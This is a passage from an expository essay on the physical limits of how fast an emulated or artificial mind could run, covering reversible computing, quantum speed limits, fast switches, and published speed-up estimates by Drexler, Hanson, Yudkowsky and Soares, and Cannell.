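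An error in a machine with m separate digits could lead to a vast number of states, so each error creates uncertainty in proportion to m. Errors also occur m times as often as in a machine with one digit, because noise acts on every digit. The heat from correcting them therefore grows as m². Quantum mechanics limits how fast a digit with a given energy can change (the Margolus-Levitin bound), so a machine that performs R operations per second needs a number of digits at least proportional to R. Its heat must then grow as R².

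The amount of heat also depends on how often the machine checks for errors. If it has little contact with its surroundings, the chance of an error between two checks grows as the square of the time between them. Checking twice as often then halves the number of errors per second, which physicists call the quantum Zeno effect. But each check takes time, and the machine's total energy E, including the energy of its mass, limits how many it can make per second. If the machine can get rid of S units of heat per second, its rate is at most

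R ≤ constant × √(S × E)

If the machine has more contact with its surroundings, the chance of an error is proportional to the time between checks, so checking more often makes no difference. The best design divides the machine into as many separately corrected parts as possible. Each part needs some minimum energy, so the number of parts is at most proportional to E. Earley arrives at the same formula.

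The last step is geometry. E grows with the machine's volume V, while the heat it can shed grows with its surface area A, so

R ≤ constant × √(A × V)

An ordinary computer's rate grows only in proportion to its surface area A. For a sphere of radius r, the ordinary rate grows as r² and the reversible rate as r^(5/2). If parts fill the sphere, their number grows as r³, so when a reversible machine divides its work among all of them, the rate of each part falls as r^(−1/2).

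| Width | Number of parts | Total rate, ordinary | Total rate, reversible | Speed of each part, ordinary | Speed of each part, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 32 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1/100 | 1/10 |

The entries are relative to a machine of width 1. They show how each type of machine changes with size, but not which of the two is faster at width 1.

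In *Reversibility for Efficient Computing*, Frank (1999) argued that reversible machines gain an advantage as they get larger, though Frank found them less efficient by traditional measures, which ignore heat. Earley (2021) extended the result to all computers, quantum or classical, in a doctoral thesis, *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers*. Earley also found that molecular computers lose some of the advantage when their parts have to communicate or share resources, though they can still scale better than ordinary machines. An emulated brain would lose some of the advantage too, since its neurons exchange signals all the time.

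In principle, a machine with little contact with its surroundings would not have to be divided up. It could use all its available operations for a single chain of steps, which would suit a fast mind. Earley considers this unlikely to work, because the operator would have to check the entire machine in a single measurement or insulate all its parts from one another's heat.

Levitin and Toffoli, in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, also trace the heat to error correction. For a quantum bit that switches R times per second, with a probability ε of error each time, they calculate a heat of

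hRε/2 per step, or hR²ε/2 per second

where h is Planck's constant. Unlike Earley, they treat the error probability as a given number and do not derive how it depends on speed. Earley objects that their more general formula divides the heat by the number of states the machine passes through, a number that itself grows with speed. If ε stays fixed, the formula then implies that heat per second grows only in proportion to R.

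Levitin and Toffoli note that a correction usually releases more heat than hRε/2 when the heat must go into warm surroundings. With an error probability of 1%, each step creates about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Removing it at room temperature releases at least 8% of the Landauer bound, however slowly the machine runs. A reversible computer must therefore also be very reliable to run far below the bound.

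### Many slow minds or one fast one

The wire with an RC of 10 picoseconds shows what all this means for minds. Suppose that each millisecond of brain activity takes 100 device steps in a row, so that each step can last 10/k microseconds. Charging and discharging the wire gradually then loses a fraction 2RC/τ of the usual energy, which comes to k/500,000. If an ordinary machine needs 20 × k watts, the reversible one needs

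20k × k/500,000 = k²/25,000 watts

The table compares what the two machines could do with 400 kilowatts.

| Number of minds | k of each, ordinary | k of each, reversible | Total seconds of thought per second, ordinary | Total seconds of thought per second, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10 million |
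| 1 million | 0.02 | 100 | 20,000 | 100 million |

A fixed amount of power produces the same total amount of thought on the ordinary machine, however many minds share it. On the reversible machine, a hundred times as many minds think ten times as much in total, each at a tenth of the speed. An operator who wanted the most thought per kilowatt would run many slow minds.

The comparison overstates the reversible machine's advantage in some ways. Undoing the arithmetic might double its heat, which would reduce each k by about 30%. The machine in the last row also needs as much hardware as a million brains, which would fill 1,300 cubic metres if it were as compact as a brain, and leakage at such low speeds could cancel much of the saving. Quanta Magazine (2025) calls AI the most promising use for reversible chips because AI programs already divide their work among many processors. Dividing the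 work increases throughput but does not speed up a single chain of thought.

As k rises, the advantage shrinks, and at k = 500,000 it disappears. The joint limit set by heat and signal delay also takes a different form. If the flat panel produces p × k² watts, where p is its power at k = 1, the same calculation as before gives

k ≤ (ct)^(1/2) × (q/p)^(1/4)

If t is 10 milliseconds and q is 1 kilowatt per square centimetre, as before, and p is 1/25,000 watt, the limit is 1.2 million. An ordinary machine could reach 1.7 million, so at these speeds a designer would do better to switch the voltages suddenly.

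A reversible machine with lower losses could overtake an ordinary one, but its limit rises only as the fourth root of the reduction in losses. Raising the limit tenfold, to 12 million, would require losses 10,000 times smaller. The machine would then be 24 centimetres wide and give off 600 kilowatts. Matching the 68 million that an ordinary machine could reach at the Landauer bound would require losses about ten million times smaller.

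### Ice River

In August 2025 Vaire tested a chip called Ice River, which recycles some of its energy. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a built-in power supply that recovers energy. The supply is a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. It raises the voltage gradually to charge the wires and takes back part of the energy as the voltage falls.

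Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip uses 22-nanometre technology and runs at 500 megahertz. It gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. Each factor is the energy that a conventional supply would lose in driving the same circuit, divided by the energy that the resonator lost, so a factor of 1 would mean no saving. The adder therefore lost 1/1.41, or 71%, of the usual energy, which agrees with the 30% saving, and the capacitors lost 56%.

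Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. Before the chip arrived, Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that Vaire had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. Quantum Zeitgeist says that higher factors would require a frequency closer to one gigahertz, the company's next target. The coils in a resonator can lose a smaller share of their energy per cycle at higher frequencies. The rule that slower switching wastes less energy covers only the logic.

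Ice River is far from the physical limits. A wire that switches at 0.82 volts uses about 230,000 times the Landauer bound, and a saving of 30% barely changes that. If a machine could keep the same saving at much higher speeds, the joint limit for an ordinary emulation would rise by about 12%. At 500 megahertz, with 100 sequential steps per millisecond of brain activity, k is at most 5,000.

Vaire planned a second chip with better logic, but no results from it have appeared yet. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, described the company's chips in 2026 as proof of concept and not yet commercial products. Vaire's website, which has news up to 21 September 2026, announces no successor to Ice River. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream, partly because adiabatic circuits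 are slow. Packing more circuits together would make up for their slowness but raise the price.

### Would a reversible mind be conscious?

Undoing the arithmetic of a single millisecond does not reverse anything a person would recognise as a thought. But a machine that undid longer stretches to save memory, as in Bennett's 1989 method, would take the emulated brain backwards through whole thoughts. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers whether the simulated person would then have the same experiences a second time, have them in some reversed form, or have no experiences at all because the two runs cancel out.

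The person could not notice the reversal, because at each moment of the backward run the brain is in a state it also passed through in the forward run, with the same memories. But in the backward run, a decision causes the weighing of reasons instead of resulting from it. Someone who thinks that a mind depends on states causing one another in the right order could therefore accept the forward run as a mind but deny that the backward run is thinking at all.

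Aaronson explores a more radical answer, in which even the forward run might not be conscious. He assumes that consciousness depends on how matter is organised, so it needs neither a soul nor living tissue. He also assumes that carrying out the right computation is not enough for consciousness. In support, he describes a gigantic table that lists a brain's response to every possible series of sensations, and an encrypted simulation whose only key is in another galaxy. Many people hesitate to call either one conscious, although both would give the right answers.

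Aaronson then proposes a condition that would exclude such cases. A conscious system must "participate fully in the Arrow of Time", meaning it must constantly amplify microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records that nobody could ever undo. A quantum computer that simulates a brain and then perfectly reverses the simulation has to prevent this, because any record left in its surroundings would spoil the reversal. If the premises are true, the simulated brain is not conscious, even if it behaves just like a person.

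The proposed condition is the weak point, as Aaronson largely admits. He does not claim to know that it is true, and he has no independent argument for it that he finds convincing. He recommends it because it would solve several puzzles. For instance, it gives a reason to refuse a painless death in exchange for a copy of oneself on Mars, since the copy would have no direct causal connection to the original's microscopic state.

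One objection to Aaronson's condition is that nothing may be truly irreversible. If the solar system were inside a perfectly reflecting box, every record would eventually be undone, and under that condition nobody in the box would be conscious. Aaronson replies that in our expanding universe some records leave at the speed of light and can never return. He accepts the odd consequence that whether a system meets the condition now could depend on events billions of years later.

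Functionalists, who hold that mental states are defined by what they do and how they cause one another, can reply more directly that the same thoughts cause one another in the same order whether or not the machine leaves permanent traces in the outside world. Daniel Freeman, a reader of Aaronson's essay, imagines a sealed, reversible quantum computer that simulates two copies of him talking, and argues that to each copy the conversation would feel no different from a real one. He would accept that reversibility is a matter of degree, since even a thermometer or a microphone would connect the simulation to the world's arrow of time, but not that it sharply divides conscious from unconscious systems.

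The dispute would be hard to settle by observation. A simulated person might say during the forward run that they were conscious, but they would say so whichever view was right. Once the machine had completely undone the run, it would retain no memory of the experience.

For the reference emulation, the choice between reversible and ordinary hardware may not matter even if Aaronson is right. A fast adiabatic machine would still give off many kilowatts of heat, which would carry irreversible traces of its activity into its surroundings. But Aaronson also doubts that a system is conscious if an outsider could, without destroying it, make a digital copy that accurately predicts what it will do. Digital computers allow such copies whether or not their logic is reversible, so this doubt applies equally to emulations on either kind of hardware.

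This part of the proposal could also imply that people are not conscious. If someone scanned a living brain without harming it and the emulation behaved as the brain did, brains would allow such copies too. Aaronson considers it an open question whether they do. On the similar worry about the reflecting box, he says such a discovery would be a reason to abandon the condition rather than to conclude that nobody was ever conscious.

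## Quantum limits on the rate of change

Planck's constant, h (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change, so even a computer that gave off no heat would need energy to work quickly. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* (Beenakker, 2007) lists this as a third basic constraint on computers, alongside signal delay and the Landauer bound. The computer must contain the energy but does not have to use it up, and can use it again for the next step.

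For ordinary matter, this limit is about one femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, which would let the reference emulation reach a k of about 10⁸. Far larger figures, such as 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of matter, describe throughput, which has little bearing on the speed of one mind.

### Bremermann's limit

In 1962 Hans Bremermann asked how fast a data processor of a given mass could possibly work. His argument combines relativity with quantum theory. A processor of mass m has a total energy of mc², so it cannot use more than that. Bremermann took the uncertainty relation of quantum theory to mean that an operation lasting Δt needs an energy of at least h/Δt. The shortest possible operation then lasts h/mc², and the processor can handle at most

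mc²/h bits per second

For one kilogram, the limit is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Gorelik (2009) recounts in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* that Bremermann also calculated the limit for a computer with the mass of the Earth, about 10⁷⁵ bits per second. Bremermann pointed out that even this is tiny compared with the roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ ways to colour a grid of 100 by 100 cells in black and white, so no computer could try them all.

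### The Margolus-Levitin bound

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a more precise result in the 1990s. If a quantum system's average energy is E above the lowest energy it can have, it needs at least

h/4E seconds

to reach a state that a measurement could distinguish from the original with certainty.

An atom with two energy levels, 0 and 2E, can change exactly this fast. Suppose it is in an equal superposition of both levels, so its average energy is E. Each part has a phase, which turns like a clock hand at a rate equal to that part's energy divided by h. The lower level's hand stands still, while the upper level's hand makes 2E/h turns per second. After half a turn, which takes h/4E seconds, hands that began in the same direction point in opposite directions, and the new state is fully distinguishable from the old one. After another half turn,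 the atom returns to its original state.

Adding some very high energy levels, whose hands turn faster, might seem to offer a way around this. An older bound, h/4ΔE, did not exclude it. Here ΔE is the spread of the system's energies, which can be enormous even if the average is low. Margolus and Levitin showed that the average sets a limit of its own. If the system has energy Eₙ with probability pₙ, the overlap between its original state and its state after t seconds is

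S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h)

The two states are fully distinguishable when S = 0. The proof uses the fact that cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) for every x from zero upwards. Applying this to each term of the sum, with x = 2πEₙt/h, gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

A computer has to pass through a long series of different states. Margolus and Levitin found that each step in such a series takes at least h/2E, twice the minimum time for a swing between two states. An extra joule can therefore add at most 3 × 10³³ steps per second. Noise slows a system further. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a system in a random mixture that includes all its possible states can never quite reach the bound.

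For one kilogram of matter with all its energy available, the Margolus–Levitin limit of 4E/h is four times Bremermann's figure, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Critics have argued that Bremermann misread the uncertainty relation and overlooked that several states can have the same energy. Margolus and Levitin proved a theorem about isolated systems governed by fixed forces. Their theorem counts changes of state, whereas Bremermann counted bits, and its E includes only energy above the minimum. A stone in its lowest energy state therefore has an E of zero and never changes, even though it still has an energy of mc².

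### A laptop as hot as an explosion

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the bound to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop". Its total energy E is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the bound, 4E/h, is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The laptop can reach this figure only if all its mass acts as usable energy. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the atoms, where it contributes nothing to the logic. Using it would require turning the atoms into radiation, which would release as much energy as 21 million tons of TNT. The laptop would have to keep this energy inside its one-litre volume and control it precisely enough to compute.

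Lloyd estimated the laptop's memory by treating its contents as light in a box. Light with that much energy in one litre has a temperature of about 590 million kelvin. Its entropy, which measures how many different states it could be in, corresponds to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. If the laptop uses all of these bits, each one can change about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second.

Correcting errors would be difficult because the laptop has to move the information about each error into its surroundings as heat. At 590 million kelvin, its surface would radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. That radiation would carry away only about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second, so the laptop could tolerate only about one error in every ten billion operations. It would also have to replace all its energy about every 0.2 nanoseconds. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly, which also follows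 from Earley's limit on reversible computers.

The ultimate laptop is also extremely parallel. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the 10-centimetre device, and in that time each bit can change about eight billion times. Distant parts would therefore have to work separately for billions of steps before they could exchange results.

Squeezing the laptop would shorten the distances. The total number of operations per second would stay the same, because it depends only on the energy, but the laptop would have fewer bits, so each could change more often. In the extreme case, the laptop becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, about two trillionths of the radius of a proton. It then has 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, and each takes about 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds to change. A signal could travel around the edge of the hole in less than a quarter of that time, so any bit could influence any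 other within a single step.

Such a black hole could perform up to 10³² operations in the roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds before it evaporated. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which does not yet exist, to determine whether anyone could program it or read the result from its radiation.

### Why the total is not a speed

If each of the reference emulation's 10¹⁵ synaptic events takes 100 operations, a second of mental activity takes 10¹⁷ operations. Lloyd's total is 5 × 10³³ times this number, but signal delay limits an emulation spread across the whole laptop to k = 3 × 10⁷. At k = 5 × 10³³, a millisecond of brain activity would last 2 × 10⁻³⁷ seconds, in which light travels far less than the width of a proton.

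The total rate of operations is misleading because it does not depend on how the machine is organised. Lloyd points out that if a designer divides the same energy among a million times as many logic gates, each gate runs a million times slower and the total stays the same. The bound therefore limits throughput, and applies equally to one long chain of steps and to many short ones.

The laptop would be better suited to running many minds. At 7 bytes per synapse, its memory could hold about 380 trillion emulations, each in a cube 1.4 micrometres wide. Signal delay would limit each emulation to a k of about 2 × 10¹². If each millisecond of brain activity took 10,000 consecutive bit flips, the energy available per bit would limit k to almost the same value. Concentrating the energy in fewer bits would speed up each sequence of flips, but signals would still have to cross the emulation. So even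 this laptop, which nobody could build, would run a mind at less than a billionth of a billionth of the speed calculated from the total.

### One femtosecond per step

A more useful limit comes from the energy of a single step. The electrons that hold solid materials together have energies of a few electronvolts, so a device made of ordinary matter cannot put much more than that into one particle without damaging itself. For one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules,

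h/4E = 1.03 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds

Lloyd arrives at a similar rate for ordinary matter, about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second. The effect on k for the reference emulation depends on sequential depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another.

| Energy per step | Least time per step | k with 10,000 steps per brain millisecond | k with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 eV (Landauer bound at room temperature) | 58 fs | 1.7 million | 170 million |
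| 1 eV | 1.03 fs | 97 million | 9.7 billion |
| 10 eV | 0.10 fs | 970 million | 97 billion |

With 10,000 steps of one electronvolt each, k can be at most about 10⁸. The stricter bound for a long series of states would halve every speed in the table. Using 10 electronvolts per step would make the machine ten times faster, but that is enough to knock electrons out of many kinds of atom.

Keeping all that energy in the machine would be hard. If each of the 10¹⁷ operations in a second of mental activity lost its electronvolt as heat, an emulation at k = 10⁸ would give off 1.6 megawatts. Signal delay would also limit its width to 3 centimetres. A flat panel of that size, cooled on one side at 1 kilowatt per square centimetre, could shed only about 9 kilowatts. At speeds near 10⁸, the machine would therefore have to recover more than 99% of its energy at each step.

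The quantum limit has little effect on today's circuits. Charging and discharging a wire of one femtofarad at 0.82 volts takes about 4,200 electronvolts, enough in principle to allow a change in a quarter of an attosecond (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds). The fastest circuits that Hanson cites take 1.5 picoseconds, six million times as long. Lloyd explains that conventional computers use huge numbers of electrons to represent each bit, mainly because this makes the computers reliable and easy to manufacture. This wire moves about 5,000 electrons, each with less than one electronvolt.

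Some quantum computers already work at the limit, though not at high speed. Lloyd's example is machines that store bits in the magnetic directions of atomic nuclei. The energies are so small that, by Lloyd's formula, a hydrogen nucleus in a strong field of 10 tesla needs about a nanosecond to flip.

### Computing with almost no energy

Lloyd and Beenakker treat 4E/h as the maximum number of operations per second. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, shows that this limit does not follow from the Margolus–Levitin theorem, because a computer can perform many operations without each one producing a state fully distinguishable from the one before.

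A calculation of G steps can be modeled as a particle on a row of G positions, where the particle's position records how many steps the machine has completed. In an ordinary computer, the particle is at one position at a time, and every move leads to a state fully distinguishable from the last. Jordan instead spreads the particle out as a wave about G positions wide. When the wave advances by one position, the new wave overlaps almost completely with the old one, so the state has hardly changed.

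The design adds idle steps before and after the calculation to make room for the wave. By the time the whole wave has passed over the calculation, the machine has performed all G steps but has gone through only about three fully distinguishable states. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the steps happen in the right order. In Jordan's worked example, a measurement at the end finds the completed result at least 88% of the time.

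A broad wave needs very little energy. The number of steps per second per joule grows in proportion to G, so it has no upper limit. Energy alone therefore cannot limit the speed of computing, and the figure of 10⁸ for the reference emulation is not a strict maximum.

The Margolus-Levitin theorem still holds. The design reduces the energy a calculation needs, but speeds it up only if the forces between the machine's parts become stronger. Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited speed, but leaves open whether any design could reach it with forces of limited strength. In ordinary matter, the forces between parts correspond to energies of a few electronvolts, so a femtosecond per step is still a reasonable estimate.

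It is also unclear whether Jordan's machine could tolerate noise. Running a mind on it would pose a further problem, because a mind has to respond to the outside world. Any response would reveal roughly how far the calculation had progressed, which would narrow the wave and raise its energy.

Jordan suggests a firmer limit could come from how closely a machine can pack its bits. If neighbouring bits are 0.3 nanometres apart, roughly the spacing of atoms in a solid, light takes one attosecond to travel between them. If 10,000 steps must happen in a row, and each requires a signal to travel between neighbouring bits, k could be at most 10¹¹.

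### Size and gravity

Gorelik's criticism of Bremermann concerns the size of the processor. By ignoring size, Bremermann in effect assumed that signals cross the processor instantly. For a processor of width L, an operation that involves the whole machine must last at least as long as the larger of

h/mc² and L/c

Making the processor smaller reduces L/c, but a mass squeezed into too small a space becomes a black hole. Combining the two conditions with this size limit gives a minimum operation time of about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, whatever the mass. This is close to the Planck time, below which current theories of physics stop working. Bremermann's formula allows a one-gram processor to complete an operation in a much shorter time, 10⁻⁴⁷ seconds.

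Gorelik therefore replaces Bremermann's limit with a fixed maximum of about 10⁴³ operations per second for a processor that performs one step at a time. This correction doesn't change Lloyd's total, which adds up the operations of many bits working in parallel. Each bit of the ultimate laptop takes 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds to change, far longer than the Planck time. The new maximum hardly matters for a mind, because it would allow k = 10³⁶ at 10,000 steps per millisecond of brain activity.

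Signal delay within each step matters much more, because light travels only 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond. If signals travel an average distance d in each of 10,000 steps, k can be at most 30 metres divided by d.

| Distance per step | Light crosses it in | Highest k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 µm | 1 fs | 100 million |
| 10 µm | 33 fs | 3 million |
| 1 mm | 3.3 ps | 30,000 |

A k of 10⁸ therefore requires nearly all the steps in a chain to take place within a space smaller than a bacterium.

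### The fastest switches so far

Conventional transistors are about a thousand times slower than the femtosecond limit. The fastest can operate at more than 800 gigahertz, according to the physicist Mohammed Hassan, quoted in Wiley Industry News. A 2015 experiment cited in *Ultrafast Current Switching from Quantum Geometry in Semimetals* (2026) amplified a signal at one terahertz, or one cycle per picosecond.

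Light can control a current much faster. In *Light-induced quantum tunnelling current in graphene*, Sennary, Shah and colleagues (2025) built a transistor from graphene and silicon and drove it with laser pulses lasting 6.5 femtoseconds. They split each pulse in two. When they changed the delay between the halves by 630 attoseconds, the part of the current that follows the light's electric field fell from 29 nanoamperes to less than 1.

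A change in 630 attoseconds is faster than the 1.03 femtoseconds calculated for one electronvolt, but it does not break the quantum bound. It requires at least 1.6 electronvolts, and a laser pulse has far more energy than that.

The experiment does not show that the transistor could switch again every 630 attoseconds. The detector that measures the current takes milliseconds to respond, so the researchers reconstructed the fast changes by comparing measurements at different delays. They estimate that about 10% of the variation could come from interference between the two beams and from changes in a slower part of the current, whose electrons take tens of picoseconds to settle. If every step had to wait 30 picoseconds for these electrons, and each brain millisecond required a chain of 10,000 steps, k could not exceed about 3,300.

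Results from 2026 come close to the same speed. Researchers at the Technion in Israel used laser pulses and a scanning tunnelling microscope to control the direction of electron flow, and reconstructed movements lasting 860 attoseconds, according to ynet's *פריצת דרך* (2026). Switching a beam of light takes longer. ynetnews' *Israeli-linked breakthrough pushes light control to record speeds* (2026) describes a thin surface covered with tiny silicon structures that can redirect a beam by up to 13 degrees in 74 femtoseconds. A laser pulse triggers the change by briefly altering the silicon, and switching took about as long as the pulse.

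The table shows how fast the reference emulation would run at these times if 10,000 such events could occur one after another for each millisecond of brain activity simulated. None of the experiments attempted such a sequence.

| Event | Time | k with 10,000 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Switching in the fastest circuits Hanson cites | 1.5 ps | 67,000 |
| Silicon surface redirecting light (2026) | 74 fs | 1.4 million |
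| Quantum limit at 1 eV | 1.03 fs | 97 million |
| Electron movement at the Technion (2026) | 0.86 fs | 120 million |
| Current in the graphene transistor (2025) | 0.63 fs | 160 million |

Flashes of light can be even shorter, though a pulse performs no logic by itself. *A new record set for attosecond isolated light pulses?* (Johnson, 2026) reports single pulses of 18 attoseconds. By the Margolus-Levitin formula, a change that fast needs at least 57 electronvolts, far more than the bonds in a solid can withstand.

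The next task is to connect fast switches to one another. Bechhofer, Ritzkowsky and colleagues (2026) note in *Compact Circuit Models for Nanoantenna-Based Lightwave Electronics* that researchers have demonstrated logic on individual light pulses, but that computing at these speeds also requires memory, data transfer and multi-step operations. Their circuit model cuts the time needed to simulate such devices from hours to seconds, so that engineers can design larger networks.

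In their simulations, signals travel along the gold wires at 35% of the speed of light and weaken with distance. At that speed, a signal would take 1.9 femtoseconds to travel the length of one of their 200-nanometre antennas, almost twice the minimum time set by the quantum limit for a step of one electronvolt.

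## How large the published estimates are and whether they hold

Published estimates of how fast a mind could run range from about a thousand to billions of times human speed. The table lists the main limits on the reference emulation, from lowest to highest. The lowest limit that applies to a machine's design determines how fast it can run.

| Limit | Main assumption | Highest k |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential steps on ordinary processors | 10,000 steps of 1 ns per brain millisecond | 100 |
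| Heat, in a machine the size of a brain | 20 W at k = 1, cooling of 1 kW/cm² | 30,000 |
| Sequential steps in the fastest circuits | 10,000 steps of 1.5 ps per brain millisecond | 67,000 |
| Heat and signal delay, metal wires | all the energy goes into wires, which lengthen with the machine | 390,000 |
| Heat and signal delay, adiabatic circuits | wires that respond in 10 ps, 100 steps per brain millisecond | 1.2 million |
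| Heat and signal delay, ordinary circuits | the brain's energy per synaptic event | 1.7 million |
| Signal delay alone | 10 cm wide, signals at the speed of light | 30 million |
| Heat and signal delay, Landauer bound | 100 bits per event, erased slowly | 68 million |
| Quantum limit | 10,000 steps of 1 eV per brain millisecond | 97 million |

The limits on sequential steps do not apply to analog circuits such as those of BrainScaleS-1, which runs at k = 10,000.

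### Drexler's coffee mug

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler estimated that an electronic brain could run about a million times faster than a living one. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals are about a million times faster. Drexler expected molecule-sized parts to fit such a brain into less than a cubic centimetre, and the shorter signal paths could raise the speed-up above ten million. Cooling seemed the most likely obstacle, so Drexler also described a more cautious design with a million-fold speed-up.

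This machine is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels. Every ten seconds it does as much design work as an engineer working eight hours a day for a year. It uses 15 megawatts, and three tonnes of water a minute flow through it and come out nearly boiling. The power and water figures are consistent, since 15 megawatts would warm that much water by about 70 degrees Celsius.

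The block is smaller than a brain, and the table gives a limit of 30,000 for a brain-sized machine that sheds its heat through its outer surface. Drexler exceeds this limit by forcing water through the inside. If the pipe is 8 centimetres wide, the water must flow at 10 metres per second and remove about 300 kilowatts per square centimetre of the pipe's cross-section. That is 30 times the 10 kilowatts per square centimetre that Ao and Ramiere's simulated chip stack could handle, but it is physically possible. Channels half a millimetre wide, filling half the block, would have about 1.6 square metres of wall, which would keep the heat flux from the circuits into the water below 1 kilowatt per square centimetre. The circuits could not be ordinary silicon, which has to stay below about 85 °C.

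The energy figure is more doubtful. Drexler multiplied the brain's power use by a million, which assumes circuits as efficient as the brain. If each synaptic event took as much energy as in the record simulation on Graphcore chips, an emulation at this speed would need 12 terawatts, more than half of humanity's total power use.

Drexler did not have to count sequential steps, because every synapse in his design has its own circuit, which molecular machines rebuild as the brain learns. His million-fold speedup is within the limits of physics, but it depends on machines that nobody has built, and molecular technology has developed in other directions since 1986.

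### Hanson's top cheap speed

In *Scales*, Hanson estimates the "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which the cost of running an emulation is still nearly proportional to its speed. His estimate combines a calculation about signals with one about computing.

Signals on circuit boards travel at half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster than signals in nerve fibres. An emulation has to keep up with the fastest fibres, so the lower figure is the safe one. It is below the table's limit for signal delay. The higher figure would apply only to a brain made entirely of the slowest fibres.

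Hanson adds that a smaller emulation could run proportionally faster. This is true of signal delay, but a smaller machine is harder to cool. At the limit of 1.7 million set by heat and signal delay together, the machine is a panel 1.8 metres wide. An emulation near Hanson's speed would therefore probably have to be larger than a brain, unless coolant could remove heat as quickly as in Drexler's design.

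The second calculation assumes that a program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits. If a neuron takes 20 milliseconds to react, this gives a k of about 1.3 million. Hanson chose 10,000 because quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles.

Measurements suggest that the efficiency Hanson assumes is optimistic. The Graphcore simulation takes about 8,000 processor cycles for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, or 1.6 million cycles for 20 milliseconds. Even if each cycle took only 1.5 picoseconds, the speedup k would be about 8,300. A real clock cycle must fit many switches in a row, so it lasts much longer than one switching time. Circuits designed for this task could need far fewer cycles, and analog circuits need none, so a million remains possible. But no existing digital simulation comes close to the efficiency Hanson assumes.

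Hanson's condition that energy and cooling be cheap enough matters most, given how much the table's limits depend on heat.

### From tens of thousands to billions

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physics allows minds to think "tens of thousands (if not millions or billions)" of times faster than humans do. It gives a calculation only for the lowest of these figures.

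A transistor can switch at least a billion times per second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times per second. A transistor can therefore switch ten million times between two spikes. If the work of one spike took 1,000 switches in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an estimate of how quickly a machine could do the abstract work of human-style thinking, not how quickly it could simulate a neuron in full. The 1,000 switches cover only the information that a spike carries, not the calculation of whether the neuron should fire. They would be surprised if that calculation took well over a thousand further switches in a row. If it took exactly a thousand, the speed-up would be 5,000-fold.

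The calculation treats the 10 milliseconds between spikes as a single step. The reference emulation recalculates every millisecond, so with 1,000 switches per step and a billion switches per second, it would reach a speed-up of only k = 1,000. But the fastest circuits switch several hundred billion times per second. A speed-up of 10,000 is also below the cooling limit for a brain-sized machine, if the machine is as efficient as a brain.

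The supplement says that this speed is possible with computing hardware that already existed in 2025. That is much less plausible for an emulation. If each event used as much energy as in the Graphcore simulation, k = 10,000 would take about 120 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of average US electricity use. A mind of a different design might need far less computing than an emulated brain, but the supplement does not estimate how much.

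Speedups in the low millions are close to the joint limit for ordinary circuits, and tens of millions would require energy use near the Landauer bound. Speedups in the billions exceed every limit in the table. An emulation at k = 10⁹ would have to be no more than 3 millimetres wide for its signals to arrive in time. Even at the Landauer bound, it would give off about 290 kilowatts of heat. A cube of that width, cooled on all sides at 1 kilowatt per square centimetre, could shed only about half a kilowatt.

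A mind designed to need only one exchange between distant regions per theta cycle could be 5 centimetres wide. If it were built as a flat panel cooled on one side, it would still produce 11 times as much heat as it could shed. Reversible computing might in principle reduce the heat enough, but it loses more energy the faster it runs, and the supplement's calculation does not cover this. The supplement's claim about billions is therefore much weaker than its claim about tens of thousands.

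### Cannell's sceptical case

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be on 10 watts with the same limits on cooling. If that is right, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement in hardware by the time machines match the brain. They could go on improving hardware long after that if the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit.

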